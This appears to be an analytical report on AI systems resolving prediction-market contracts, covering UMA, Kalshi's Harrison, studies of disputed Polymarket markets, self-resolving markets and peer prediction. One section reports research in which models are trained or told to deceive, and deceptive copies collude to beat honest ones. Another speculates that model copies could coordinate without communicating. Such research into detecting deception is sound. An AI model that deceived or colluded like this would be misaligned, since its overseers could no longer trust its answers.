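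Vass and colleagues suggest running several models with different sources on a decentralised network and combining their answers, but they doubt this will be enough because models increasingly share training data and may have the same biases. The many unanimous errors in Kota's experiment later supported that doubt. Vass and colleagues also want a system that ranks the credibility of sources in real time. If a language model did the ranking, it could reintroduce the same biases.

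Both companies sell oracle services and reported on their own systems, and newer models would probably do better on the same questions.

### Who settles markets in late 2026

In July 2025 the Truth Bot only shadowed human proposers, and it is unclear whether it or a successor has since begun to propose answers that count. UMA's stated goal was a system in which "AI proposes and humans decide". If people continued to leave 98% of proposals undisputed, the AI's answer would be final for nearly all markets.

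Someone may already be using an AI agent to propose. UMA's list of approved proposers had 177 blockchain addresses in November 2025, and the entry rule covers a proposer's record but not how the proposer reaches an answer. The bot's 95% accuracy on markets where it gave a definite answer would just meet the rule's accuracy requirement.

The basic procedure has not changed much. The *UMA OOReporter Audit*, which the security firm OpenZeppelin carried out in July 2026, covers the software that connects UMA to Polymarket's new trading system. It describes how a proposer posts a bond, a challenge period follows, and an authorised resolver then settles the request. UMA's automation is meant to open these requests, which doesn't involve judging the answer.

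Polymarket began trial markets on the new system in early October 2026 and tentatively scheduled all new markets to switch to it on 2 November. The system can take verdicts from UMA, Chainlink and other sources, according to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026). Polymarket uses Chainlink's average prices to settle bets on whether an asset will go up or down, which requires no language model, unlike Chainlink's GPT-4o experiment.

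Kalshi also settles some contracts on figures from an outside supplier. In October 2026 it listed markets on industry-wide card spending, shop sales and app downloads. These will settle on numbers from the data firm Carbon Arc, according to *Kalshi Launches Sector KPI Markets Settled on Carbon Arc Data* (Tupikova, 2026).

For other markets, Kalshi has an AI agent called Harrison, which runs on Anthropic's Claude. Co-founder Luana Lopes Lara described it to Bloomberg in June 2026. According to The Paypers' summary of the interview, *Kalshi builds internal AI agent for its contracts*, one employee enters an outcome, a second decides independently, and Harrison checks whether both match its own suggested answer. Difficult cases, such as Supreme Court rulings, get another layer of review.

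The two employees can check Harrison's answer better than a price would, provided they look at the evidence themselves, because their judgement doesn't depend on what traders expect Kalshi to decide. It is unclear whether they see Harrison's suggestion before entering their own answers. If they do, they may rubber-stamp it, and three matching answers could be little better evidence than one.

Harrison also reviews draft contracts for ambiguous wording, so it could miss the same ambiguity twice, once in the draft and again when it helps resolve the question. Wording can decide how a market settles. In January 2026, Kalshi ran a market on whether a Netflix executive would say "Warner Bros." on an earnings call, and settled it on "no" because the executive said "Warner Brothers", according to PYMNTS's *Kalshi Creates AI Agent to Smooth Prediction Market Contracts*. As a check on drafts that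 doesn't depend on Harrison, Kalshi delays each new contract for an hour or two and pays users who find flaws in it.

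## Disputed bets, where AI judges are scored against a human vote

UMA built its bot for the first step of the procedure, where people rarely object to the proposed answer. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tests AI models on markets where someone did object. It compares the models' answers with Polymarket's final outcomes, which it treats as the verdicts of UMA's voters. The best model matched 89.6% of those outcomes.

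### Five models and 259 disputed markets

In October 2025 Wen and colleagues downloaded Polymarket's records and found 558 disputed events. They kept the 259 markets that had also reached a final resolution. They told five models to search the web for information from before UMA's decision and to apply Polymarket's rules. Each model judged every market three times, and they counted its majority answer.

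| Model | Matched the final outcome | Same answer in all three runs | Mismatches | Mismatches repeated in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% | 27 | 0 or more |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% | 28 | at least 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% | 31 | at least 20 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% | 56 | 0 or more |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% | 74 | at least 38 |

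The first three models are too close to rank, since only four markets separate them.

The last column is calculated from the reported counts. Qwen Max varied its answer on only 10 markets, so at least 18 of its 28 mismatches came from giving the same answer three times. If each run had independently failed to match 10.8% of outcomes, all three would have failed together on fewer than one market in the whole set. Asking Qwen Max again is therefore a poor check on its first answer. High repeatability also doesn't imply high agreement, since GPT-4o Search Preview repeated its answers much more often than GPT-4o but matched fewer outcomes.

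It is unclear how many of the 259 outcomes came from a vote. A market goes to UMA's voters only after a second dispute, but one dispute was enough for a market to enter the study. Wen and colleagues give "proposed, disputed, proposed, resolved" as the typical status history. In a market with that history, nobody disputed the second proposal, so nobody voted.

Some of the questions may also have been easy by the time the models saw them, because most disputes are about timing. Suppose someone proposes a winner before a match has ended, and a trader disputes the proposal. After the match, someone else proposes the correct result. A model that searches later only has to look up the score.

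The study reports no simple baselines for this test, so it does not show what the models add. A program that repeated the last proposal would match every outcome in the markets with only one dispute. Following the price or always answering "no" might also do well, as in the tests by UMA and Chainlink. Wen and colleagues do not report how many markets resolved yes, but if "no" was as common as in FutureSearch's set, always answering "no" would do about as well as GPT-4o Search Preview.

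The instruction to ignore later information is a weak safeguard. Like Chainlink's system, the models searched after the markets had closed, so they could still open a page that gave the result. They may also have learned the outcome in training. Kota reduced the first problem by filtering sources by date before passing them to the models.

Even a strict date limit would not make the answers independent of the final decision. While a vote is under way, the web already contains the earlier proposals, the traders' arguments and a live price. Researchers could measure how much this material helps the models by giving them saved pages about the event, with and without the pages about the market.

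Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict disputes, which would let a platform assign people to difficult markets early. Given only the rules and timestamps of 549 disputed and 549 undisputed events, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 57% and GPT-4o on 40%, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mainly from unfolding events, such as conflicting reports and late confirmation, rather than the wording of the rules. The rules must contain some signal, because GPT-4o's result is too far below 50% to be chance, but even reversing its answers would give only 60% accuracy, which is much too low for deciding which markets people should handle.

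### Who votes, and what they have at stake

When a disputed market goes to a vote, each UMA token counts as one vote, and most voters are anonymous. In May 2026, The Wall Street Journal compared blockchain records with Polymarket accounts and matched at least 60% of the past year's active voters to an account. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half the votes.

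Devor (2026) found conflicts in a larger share of cases in *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, an investigation for the financial magazine Barron's. In a random sample of 50 markets that went to a vote, 36 (72%) had voters with active bets, and in every case they voted in line with those bets. Chance does not explain the gap between this figure and the other investigation's one in five. The two investigations covered different periods and may have linked wallets to accounts in different ways. Both could also have missed voters who bet from a separate wallet.

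Voting in line with a bet does not prove bias, because someone who honestly expects a "no" may bet and vote accordingly. A voter known as Scout, who told the Journal that he did both, argued that having money at stake made him research disputes more carefully than voters without bets, who he said spent "five minutes max". A useful test would compare how often voters with and without bets were right in markets whose answers later became certain.

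Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, rejects the accusations. Its spokesman told the Journal that the foundation had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a small number of traders who had lost money. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Devor that the conflicted votes had not changed any outcomes.

Lambur's reply covers the votes these people cast, but not their influence on other voters. UMA takes part of the losing side's stake and gives it to the winning side, so every voter has a reason to vote the way they expect the majority to. In one market, people bet on whether Donald Trump would talk to the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in March 2026. According to Devor, the odds of "yes" rose to 96.5% without fresh news, apparently because a voter with about 10% of the votes had announced support for it. Polymarket then said in a note that credible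 reports did not agree that the conversation had taken place. Dozens of voters switched sides, and the market resolved to "no".

Votes that follow a large holder or a note from Polymarket are far from independent, so a lopsided result may reflect only a few separate judgements. Polymarket defends the procedure by pointing out that UMA penalises "incorrect votes". But UMA counts a vote as incorrect when it loses, so the procedure is circular even with no AI involved, because voters are judged against the result they produced.

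These problems limit what agreement with the final outcomes can show. Suppose that every question has a yes-or-no answer and that the final outcomes are wrong on a share w of the markets. If a model agrees with a share A of the outcomes, its true accuracy is

A − w + 2x

where x is the share of markets on which the outcome is wrong and the model disagrees with it. For A = 89.6% and w = 10%, the model's accuracy could be anywhere from 79.6% to 99.6%. It would be at the bottom of that range if the model repeated every mistaken outcome, and at the top if it rejected them all. A model that is much better than the voters can thus get the same score as one that is much worse.

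Polymarket has rejected at least one UMA result. Devor reports that Polymarket refunded traders and declared, "We firmly believe that UMA got this resolution wrong". A model that gave Polymarket's preferred answer would have been marked wrong if scored against UMA's result.

Some markets may have no correct answer. In one market, with over $200 million in trading, people bet on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and people disagreed about whether that was a suit. More searching cannot settle such a question, so if a model agrees with the final "no", that mainly shows that it defined "suit" as the voters did.

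### The Strategy market: what happened and what counted

In June 2026 a market ended in a dispute even though the main event was well documented. Polymarket ran a series of contracts on whether Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, would sell any of its large bitcoin holdings. Orrery's *MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by May 31, 2026?* preserves the rule from before the dispute, which was that the contract would resolve yes if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin" by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on the date in the title. Orrery's *MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by June 30, 2026?* records the same rule for the next deadline and lists information from the company and public blockchain records as the primary sources, with credible reporting as a further source.

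On 1 June, Strategy reported to the US securities regulator that it had sold 32 bitcoins for $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May (*Current Report (Form 8-K)*, 2026). The figures run to 4 p.m. Eastern Time on 31 May, almost eight hours before the deadline.

Galaxy (2026), a financial firm that held "yes" shares, describes what happened next. After the filing, the price of "yes" shares rose from 10 cents to about 80. At 1 p.m. Polymarket said in a note that nothing had confirmed a sale within the market's timeframe and that later confirmation did not qualify. The price fell below one cent within seconds. Traders disputed two proposals to resolve the market as "no", but the final review had the same result.

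Strategy's filing shows that it sold bitcoin by the deadline, but whether a sale counts if the public learns about it a day later is a question about the rules. The original text sets a deadline for the sale but none for its confirmation. Supporters of "no" argued that a market cannot resolve on information that did not exist at the cutoff. Galaxy accepts that someone could argue this in good faith, but points out that the original rules did not include this requirement.

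According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test*, voters in the dispute could choose "no" if they thought the announcement date mattered, "yes" if they thought the sale date mattered, or "too early" if they found the rules too vague. They were choosing how to interpret the rules, and evidence that the sale took place could not settle that question.

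The contracts for 30 June and 31 December resolved "yes" without a dispute. Both the sale and the filing came before those deadlines, so either interpretation gives "yes", and the outcomes don't show that Polymarket applied its rule inconsistently.

Polymarket officially treats its notes as guidance that voters should consider, but Galaxy reports that voters in practice treat them as binding and have never overturned one. ReadWrite's *Polymarket lawsuit challenges Bitcoin market resolution rules* reports that two traders have sued Polymarket over the market. They claim that the company changed the rules after the event and that it controls outcomes more than its use of UMA suggests.

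An AI judge given only the original rules and the filing would probably answer "yes", but it would probably answer "no" if its prompt also included Polymarket's note. Researchers who used the final outcome as ground truth would count "yes" as an error, even though it matches both the event and the rules traders had seen when they bet. They would give full credit to a program that copied the market price after the note.

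### An AI judge chosen before trading starts

a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* proposes a way to rule out late changes like Polymarket's note. Its author, Andrew Hall, is a political economist at Stanford who works with the firm's research lab. The firm invests in the sector, so it has an interest in the success of such systems.

Under Hall's proposal, the creator of a contract chooses an exact model version, writes the prompt and specifies the information sources. The creator records these choices on a blockchain before trading opens, so anyone who dislikes them can decline to trade. After the event, the model runs with that prompt, and its answer determines who gets paid.

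This would remove the voters' conflicts of interest, because a model has no bets or tokens. It would also prevent anyone from adding a rule after traders have bet, though fixing the rules in advance would do that even with human judges. Galaxy proposes that Polymarket lock the criteria when a market opens and label each market as depending on either the event or its confirmation. An AI judge would still need that label, since under the original wording of the Strategy contract it would have had to choose an interpretation.

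Hall argues that the judge has to be predictable but not perfect, because traders can allow for its known habits. That may make the contract fair to traders, but it also makes the price less useful as a forecast. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening, and the judge answers "yes" whenever it happens and in 15% of cases when it doesn't. The fair price of "yes" is

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.32

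so traders who understand the judge perfectly will pay 32 cents for a contract on an event with a 20% chance. Hall criticises current markets for the same kind of distortion, though with a fixed judge it would be easier to estimate.

Using one judge for many contracts also concentrates the risk. Suppose a model resolves 1,000 contracts with an average error rate of 2%, so the expected number of mistakes is 20. If p is the error rate, n the number of contracts and r the correlation between errors on any two of them, the standard deviation of the number of mistakes is

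√(n·p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r))

With r = 0, the standard deviation is about 4, so nearly all batches of 1,000 would have between 10 and 30 mistakes. With r of only 0.05, it is about 32, so many batches would have few mistakes and a few would have a hundred or more. Mistakes can be correlated when, for example, a model treats a provisional announcement as final and gets every contract wrong where that distinction decides the answer.

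UMA's voters can also share a mistaken view, but they can change their minds before the next vote. A fixed model has the same flaw on every open contract, and anyone who discovers the flaw can look for contracts it will affect and bet on the wrong outcome. Hall expects people to decide what happens when a model is obviously wrong. If they can overrule it on open contracts, traders again depend on someone's late decision, but otherwise the market has to pay out on an answer everyone knows is wrong. Using several different models would limit the damage, but Hall notes that this could also split trading among contracts that are hard to compare.

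The same model may give different answers to the same prompt. Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, explains that a computer chip runs thousands of calculations in parallel, and slight differences in the order they finish can change the model's output. A losing trader could run the prompt again and get the opposite verdict. In Wen and colleagues' study, Qwen Max's answers varied on 10 of the 259 markets and GPT-4o's on 93. Differences in search results may explain some of this variation, but they would affect a payout just as much.

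The company Gensyn has built a version of Hall's idea. The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* explains that the creator of a market on Delphi chooses the AI judge in advance, and that the judge's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot change afterwards. Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works* describes two options. Creators can use a large hosted model that searches the web, but a second run isn't guaranteed to give the same result. Alternatively, they can use a smaller setup that anyone can reproduce exactly, in which the creator looks up the data and adds it to the prompt by hand.

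Gensyn's example of the reproducible option is a market on whether the price of oil will exceed $120. The creator finds a price of $107 and enters it, and the model answers "no". Anyone can rerun the calculation and confirm this answer, but a rerun would also confirm an answer based on a false price. Delphi has no token vote to corrupt, but the creator's choice of data decides the outcome. Gensyn recommends looking for creators with a high settlement rate, which is the share of their markets they have settled, whether correctly or not.

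Reproducibility is still useful. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* argues that people can trace a bad settlement to a particular prompt, model and run. An outsider who checks the oil price on the relevant date can then show exactly where the error occurred, which is much harder with an anonymous vote.

### When the named source is wrong or late

Replacing voters with models does not help when the source named in the contract is wrong. Hall describes a market on territorial control in Ukraine that depended on a particular online map, which someone allegedly edited to influence the outcome. Five models from five developers could all read the edited map correctly and return the same wrong answer, and five careful people following the contract would do the same. Their agreement would be good evidence of what the map showed but not of who controlled the territory.

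Adding judges reduces only errors in reading the source. If five independent judges each misread a page 5% of the time, the majority misreads it about 0.1% of the time. But if the page itself is wrong 3% of the time, the panel will still be wrong about the event about 3% of the time.

A source that updates late creates a slightly different problem. One market depended on when the US Office of Personnel Management's website showed that the government shutdown had ended. Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November 2025, but the office did not update its site until the next day, so traders who had picked 12 November lost. A judge that answered "13 November" was right under the contract, and an audit that compared its answer with the exchange's verdict would have found no error, even though the shutdown had ended on 12 November.

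Sometimes a contract's rules and the facts lead to different answers. Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* describes another Polymarket contract, on whether Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency would cut $3 billion of diversity contracts before March. The tracking website named as the contract's source showed more than $3 billion, but Protos reports that the figure was false. A judge that followed the named source and a judge that investigated the cuts would have reached opposite answers, and each could have defended its answer.

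The contract's writer can prevent some of these failures. A resolver could compare a map with copies saved over the preceding weeks and escalate if there was a sudden edit near the deadline. For the shutdown, the rules could have relied on the date the law was signed. Hall recommends diverse and redundant sources, which help if they gather information separately, but not if they are news sites that all reproduce the same map.

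Adding sources also makes conflicts between them more likely. After Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, the government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. Hall notes that a market with more than $6 million in trading would resolve one way based on official information and the other way based on a consensus of credible reporting. A contract that names both therefore has to state which one prevails if they conflict.

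## Markets designed to settle without an outside answer

Some questions give a resolver nothing to consult, unlike the cases described so far, which all had a source even if it was late, wrong or in conflict with another. Whether a new rule from agency X reduced road accidents depends on what would have happened without the rule, which nobody can look up. A question about the year 2100 will have an answer, but too late to pay today's forecasters. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market for such questions that pays participants according to how their forecasts compare with the last participant's forecast.

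This market is circular by design, since nothing outside it checks the last forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, participants should still report what they believe. Those conditions are hard for people to meet, and harder for AI agents that share a model or a search engine.

### Paying people for what their answers predict

The obvious way to reward answers that nobody can check is to pay people for agreeing with each other. UMA does roughly this by penalizing voters on the losing side. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004; published in *Management Science* in 2005) explains why such payments can discourage honesty.

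In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers have a good experience 85% of the time if the product is good and 45% of the time if it is bad. If a buyer has a bad experience, the product is probably bad, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of a good experience. A website that pays the first buyer for matching the next review therefore gives her an incentive to report a good experience instead of the bad one she had.

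Miller and colleagues' alternative, peer prediction, turns her report into a forecast of another buyer's report and scores the forecast. The website calculates a 54% chance that the other buyer will report a good experience if she reports a bad one, and a 71% chance if she reports a good one. Her score is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the other buyer's actual report. After a bad experience, an honest report scores −0.69 on average and a false one −0.75. Higher scores are better, so she should be honest if she expects the other buyer to be.

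But buyers can score higher than honest ones if they all report good experiences, whatever happened to them. Each then scores ln 0.71 = −0.34, whereas honest buyers average about −0.63. A buyer who alone reported a bad experience would score lower, at ln 0.54 = −0.62. Game theorists call this an uninformative equilibrium, because no buyer can do better by changing only her own report and the reviews no longer depend on the product.

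Peer prediction also requires the website to know all these probabilities in advance. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in *Science* in 2004, does not. It asks each person for her own answer and for a forecast of how many others will give each answer. Her answer then earns

log(share of people who gave this answer / average share that people predicted)

where the average is a geometric mean. She earns a separate score for the accuracy of her forecast. The first score favours answers that are more common than people expected. If a large group of honest buyers reviews a bad product from the example, 55% report a bad experience, but their average prediction is only about 37%. The answer "bad" therefore scores 0.38 and "good" scores −0.30.

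If everyone gives the same answer and predicts that everyone will, both scores are zero. People can still coordinate, but doing so no longer earns the bonus it did in the product example. But Prelec's method assumes that people start from the same beliefs, and the original version needs a large group.

### When agreement is evidence

Economists call a participant's private evidence her signal. Suppose two resolvers have independent signals about a yes-or-no question, and each is right 80% of the time. Both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so they agree in 68%. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time (0.64/0.68). Two copies of one resolver with the same signal always agree, but they are right only 80% of the time.

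The middle row of this table uses the earlier shared-draw model, in which the two resolvers take their answer from the same source half the time.

| Signals | Resolvers agree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 68% | 94% |
| Shared half of the time | 84% | 86% |
| Identical | 100% | 80% |

A payment for agreement would reward the copies most, although their agreement is the least reliable.

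Peer prediction corrects for answers that people expect to be common, but it does not solve this problem. If one article misled both resolvers, each report still predicts the other perfectly. Two copies of a resolver that repeat a mistaken article submit the same reports as two careful readers who found the truth separately. A formula that uses only the reports must pay both pairs the same, so agreement measures truth only if something outside the formula keeps the signals separate.

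### How a self-resolving market runs

In the design that Srinivasan and colleagues prefer, the market on a yes-or-no question works as follows.

1. Participants arrive one at a time, and each takes part once. A participant sees all earlier forecasts and has a signal of her own.
2. She reports her probability that the answer is yes.
3. The market then closes with a fixed probability α. If it stays open, the next participant arrives.
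4. When the market closes, the last participant's forecast becomes the reference.
5. The last k participants receive a flat fee. The market pays everyone else according to how much she improved on the forecast before hers, judged against the reference.

If q is her forecast, q′ the one before it and r the reference, her payment is

r·log(q/q′) + (1 − r)·log((1 − q)/(1 − q′))

For example, suppose a participant raises the forecast from 50% to 70%. She earns 0.25 if the last participant says 90%, but loses 0.34 if the last participant says 20%. An operator can also run the market with contracts. A "yes" contract would then pay 90 cents if the last participant said 90%.

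Random closing solves a problem that Miller and colleagues noticed in their own scheme. If each reviewer's payment depends on a later review, the last reviewer has no reason to be honest, so neither does the one before her, and so on back to the first. Their scheme avoids this by having the last three reviewers report at the same time and scoring each against another of the three. In the self-resolving market, nobody knows when it will close, so every participant has some chance of having her forecast scored.

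The operator sets α to 1/(T + k), where T is the average number of forecasts to score. With T = 50 and k = 10, the market has a 1/60 chance of closing after each report, so it lasts 60 reports on average. Each participant has about a 15% chance of receiving the flat fee.

### Why a later forecast can stand in for the truth

The last participant has seen every forecast before hers, so she knows at least as much as anyone else in the market. Earlier participants can't know what she will forecast, but if they are honest, their best guess is their own current belief.

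The resolvers with 80% accuracy show why. Suppose a market opens at 50% and the first participant's signal is "yes", so she believes the probability is 80%. There is a 68% chance that the next signal is also "yes", which would raise the forecast to 94.1%. There is a 32% chance that it is "no", which would bring the forecast back to 50%. The average is

0.68 × 94.1% + 0.32 × 50% = 80%

Under the payment formula, her expected payment is highest when she reports the average of what the reference might be, which is what she already believes. If many more signals arrive, the reference will usually move close to the correct answer. The majority of nine such signals is right 98% of the time, by the calculation for independent panels.

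However, the last participant also sees the earlier reports, so someone could mislead her. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example that scores each forecast directly against the reference, without subtracting the previous forecast's score. The first participant's signal leads her to estimate 49%, but a different signal would have led her to estimate 99%. The next participant has almost no evidence of her own, so she believes the first report and stays near it. The first participant scores about −0.69 if she reports 49%. If she falsely claims 99%, her score improves to −0.055, because the formula rewards confident agreement.

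The gap of k participants protects against this. Each later participant brings independent evidence, so a false report has less influence as more of them arrive. Srinivasan and colleagues derive a value of k large enough to make lying unprofitable. If all signals are right 80% of the time, their formula requires k = 6, and it requires a larger k when participants differ greatly in how informative their signals are.

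If k is large enough, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and a participant who expects the others to be honest does strictly worse by lying. If the operator doesn't know how finely people's signals differ, a weaker version of the result limits what anyone can gain from lying to a small amount the operator chooses.

The uninformative equilibrium also exists here. If everyone expects all later participants to say 99%, each does best to say 99% too. But the market pays participants for improving on the previous forecast, so every scored participant earns zero except the first, who moved the forecast from its starting point. Honest participants with useful evidence expect to earn more than zero.

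That comparison leaves out the effort of finding evidence. A participant who would have to spend hours reading might prefer to copy the current forecast instead. Srinivasan and colleagues leave this problem to future work. Miller and colleagues show that an operator can compensate participants for their effort by multiplying all payments by a large enough number, but this again relies on the other participants being honest.

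Small changes to the design can also create new ways to cheat. If the reference who determines each participant's payment is always a fixed, even number of places later, participants can alternate between forecasts of 0% and 100%. Each forecast is then the opposite of the previous one and the same as the reference's, so the formula gives everyone an infinite reward. Using the last participant as everyone's reference prevents this.

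### What happens when the participants are copies

The proof depends on five assumptions. The table describes each one and how well it holds for copies of one model, or for agents that read the same pages.

| Assumption | What it requires | AI agents with shared models or pages |
|---|---|---|
| Rational, risk-neutral participants | Everyone maximises her average payment and knows that the others do | Uncertain, since a model may ignore a payment that nobody trained it to pursue |
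| Common prior | Everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities before seeing any evidence | Copies of one model should meet this better than people do |
| Stochastic relevance | Different signals lead to different forecasts, so others can work out the signal from the forecast | Fails if a model answers "95%" to both strong and weak evidence |
| Conditional independence | For a given true answer, one participant's signal gives no clue to another's | Fails when one page misleads several agents |
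| Informative signals | Every signal has some minimum value, and none is conclusive | Fails for an agent whose search could not have found the evidence |

Conditional independence is the most important assumption. It means that two resolvers' signals are related only through the truth. For example, both are likely to find report Y if it exists, which the assumption allows, but a search engine that hides the report from both would violate it.

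Shared training data can cause two problems. If two models learned the same false fact, they start from the same wrong belief. This is still a common prior, and enough independent evidence can correct it, although the proof assumes that the common prior is accurate. If the models learned to misread evidence in the same way, their signals are no longer conditionally independent.

Suppose a market opens at 50% and every participant is a copy with the same signal, which is right 80% of the time. If the signal is "yes", the first copy reports 80%. If the second treats that report as separate evidence and adds its own signal, it reports 94%. Each further copy that does the same multiplies the odds by four, so the fifth reports 99.9%, even though the answer is still wrong in 20% of cases.

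The payments encourage this. The reference is even closer to 100%, so the first five copies earn a total of about 0.69. If the market paid them against the true outcome, together they would lose 0.69 on average. Honest reporting also no longer earns the most. A first copy that foresees the reference can earn 0.69 by jumping straight to 99.9%, compared with 0.47 by reporting the 80% it believes.

If the copies knew they all had the same signal, every copy after the first would leave the forecast at 80%. The copies would be reporting honestly, and the market's forecast would be well calibrated but no more accurate than a single copy's.

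Models from different companies would do somewhat better. The average error correlation among Kota's three models was about 0.6, and at that level the formula gives at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7, effective votes, no matter how many models take part. Six such agents would provide far fewer than six independent signals, although effective votes are not the same as the k in the proof.

Copies may also find it easier to coordinate. Srinivasan and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which everyone swaps "yes" and "no", but dismiss it because people are extremely unlikely to settle on it together. Copies that reason in the same way might arrive at the same strategy without communicating. This is speculative, but that reason for dismissing the equilibrium is weaker for copies than for strangers.

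### Peer prediction with language models

Srinivasan and colleagues did not test their market, and they describe earlier peer prediction experiments with people as limited, with mixed results. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) tested peer prediction on language models, but without a sequence of forecasts or a market.

In their method, several models answer the same question, and a separate "expert" model measures how much one answer helps it to predict another. If A and B are two answers, A earns

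log P(B given A) − log P(B)

where both probabilities come from the expert. If reading A makes B much less surprising, A earns a high score. Nobody needs to know the correct answer. The questions, about 37,000 in total, came mostly from mathematics, science and general exams.

To test whether peer-prediction scores can be used to train a model to be honest, Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

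Small experts were often better than large ones at telling honest answers from deceptive ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't solve the question itself, so it relies heavily on the answer it has just read, and a false answer harms its predictions more. An ordinary judge model did worse than random guessing at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, whereas peer prediction still worked with size gaps of more than 100 times.

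A resolver needs correct answers as well as honest ones, and the results for correctness are weaker. The table gives the correlation between each method's scores and whether the answers were correct.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

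With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to get higher peer-prediction scores. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong label tend to be low even for a good method. When they averaged scores and accuracy by subject, the correlation was 0.50. But this does not explain why some correlations were negative, and an operator who can run a capable judge would do better to use it, at least on questions like these.

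The results also depended heavily on the subject. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. General knowledge is probably the closest of these to questions about events, because both depend more on knowing facts than on reasoning. The comparison is rough, because a resolver can search for facts and these models could not.

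The most relevant test for shared errors used four copies of one model and told some of them to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored better. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest copies still scored higher when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. Qiu and colleagues' proofs cover only a participant who deceives alone, and the researchers leave collusion as an open problem.

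Honest agents that have all read the same false article could look to the expert like a deceptive majority, because their answers would also support one another. They might be harder to detect, since their answers could cite a real page. Qiu and colleagues did not test this case.

### Which changes might restore independence

Srinivasan and colleagues describe a variant with two parallel markets on the same question. Participants in one can't see forecasts in the other, and each market provides the reference for the other, so participants can't use their forecasts to mislead their own reference. However, they now have a reason to move their forecasts towards the starting probability unless the reference has enough independent evidence. Each market also collects only half of the information. For AI agents, a larger problem is that both markets may still rely on the same search results, because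 only the forecasts are kept separate.

Separating the evidence would address this more directly. An operator could give one agent the agency's own records, another a newspaper archive and a third the parliamentary minutes, and run them on models from different developers. The operator could also require each agent to list its sources, and count agents that relied on the same page as one participant when checking for k independent signals. They would still have to check that the sources had not copied from one another.

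Another approach is to run the agents on questions with known answers and measure how often they get the same ones wrong. Qiu and colleagues recommend a similar test for choosing an expert model. The result may not hold for the questions that most need such a market, because models that make separate mistakes about published reports could still share a mistaken theory about the effects of a road-safety rule.

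If the operator has k trusted participants, Srinivasan and colleagues suggest placing them at the end of the market. Earlier participants then have a reason to be honest, because a well-informed and honest forecast will decide the payments. For this to help with AI agents, the trusted participants must find their own evidence instead of adjusting the last forecast they see. The market still depends on an outside judgement, but the operator needs it only once for all the earlier forecasts.

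## Training forecasters on answers that a model resolved

In a self-resolving market, participants earn more by moving towards the final forecast. Developers similarly train forecasting models to match a resolver's verdicts, so the models can learn the resolver's tendencies.

In the training loop that Report Y describes, a model reads an October article about agency X and writes a question. A resolver searches later articles and labels the outcome "yes" or "no". The forecaster sees only articles from October or earlier and gives a probability. A formula computes a reward from the probability and the label, and training makes reasoning that earns high rewards more likely.

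GRPO, a common training method, has the forecaster answer each question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose four answers put the probability of "yes" at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the labelled outcome. If the label is "yes", the rewards are −1.61, −0.92, −0.51 and −0.22, and their average is −0.81. Training therefore strengthens the reasoning behind the 60% and 80% answers and weakens the reasoning behind the other two. If the label is mistakenly "no", training strengthens the reasoning behind the 20% and 40% answers instead and weakens the rest.

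Automation makes such training affordable. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, spent about $2,200 on a set of 52,183 training questions with answers. People would need about 11,300 hours to resolve that many questions by hand at 13 minutes each, the time FutureSearch's manual resolution took.

### A resolver that searches later news

Lightning Rod Labs, a company that sells forecasting models, has trained models on both market settlements and model-generated answers. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) first trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions that Polymarket had settled. They then added 100,000 questions that the company's software had written and answered without human help. *FutureWorld* (2026), a later paper on training forecasters, wrongly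 describes all 110,000 questions as resolved Polymarket events.

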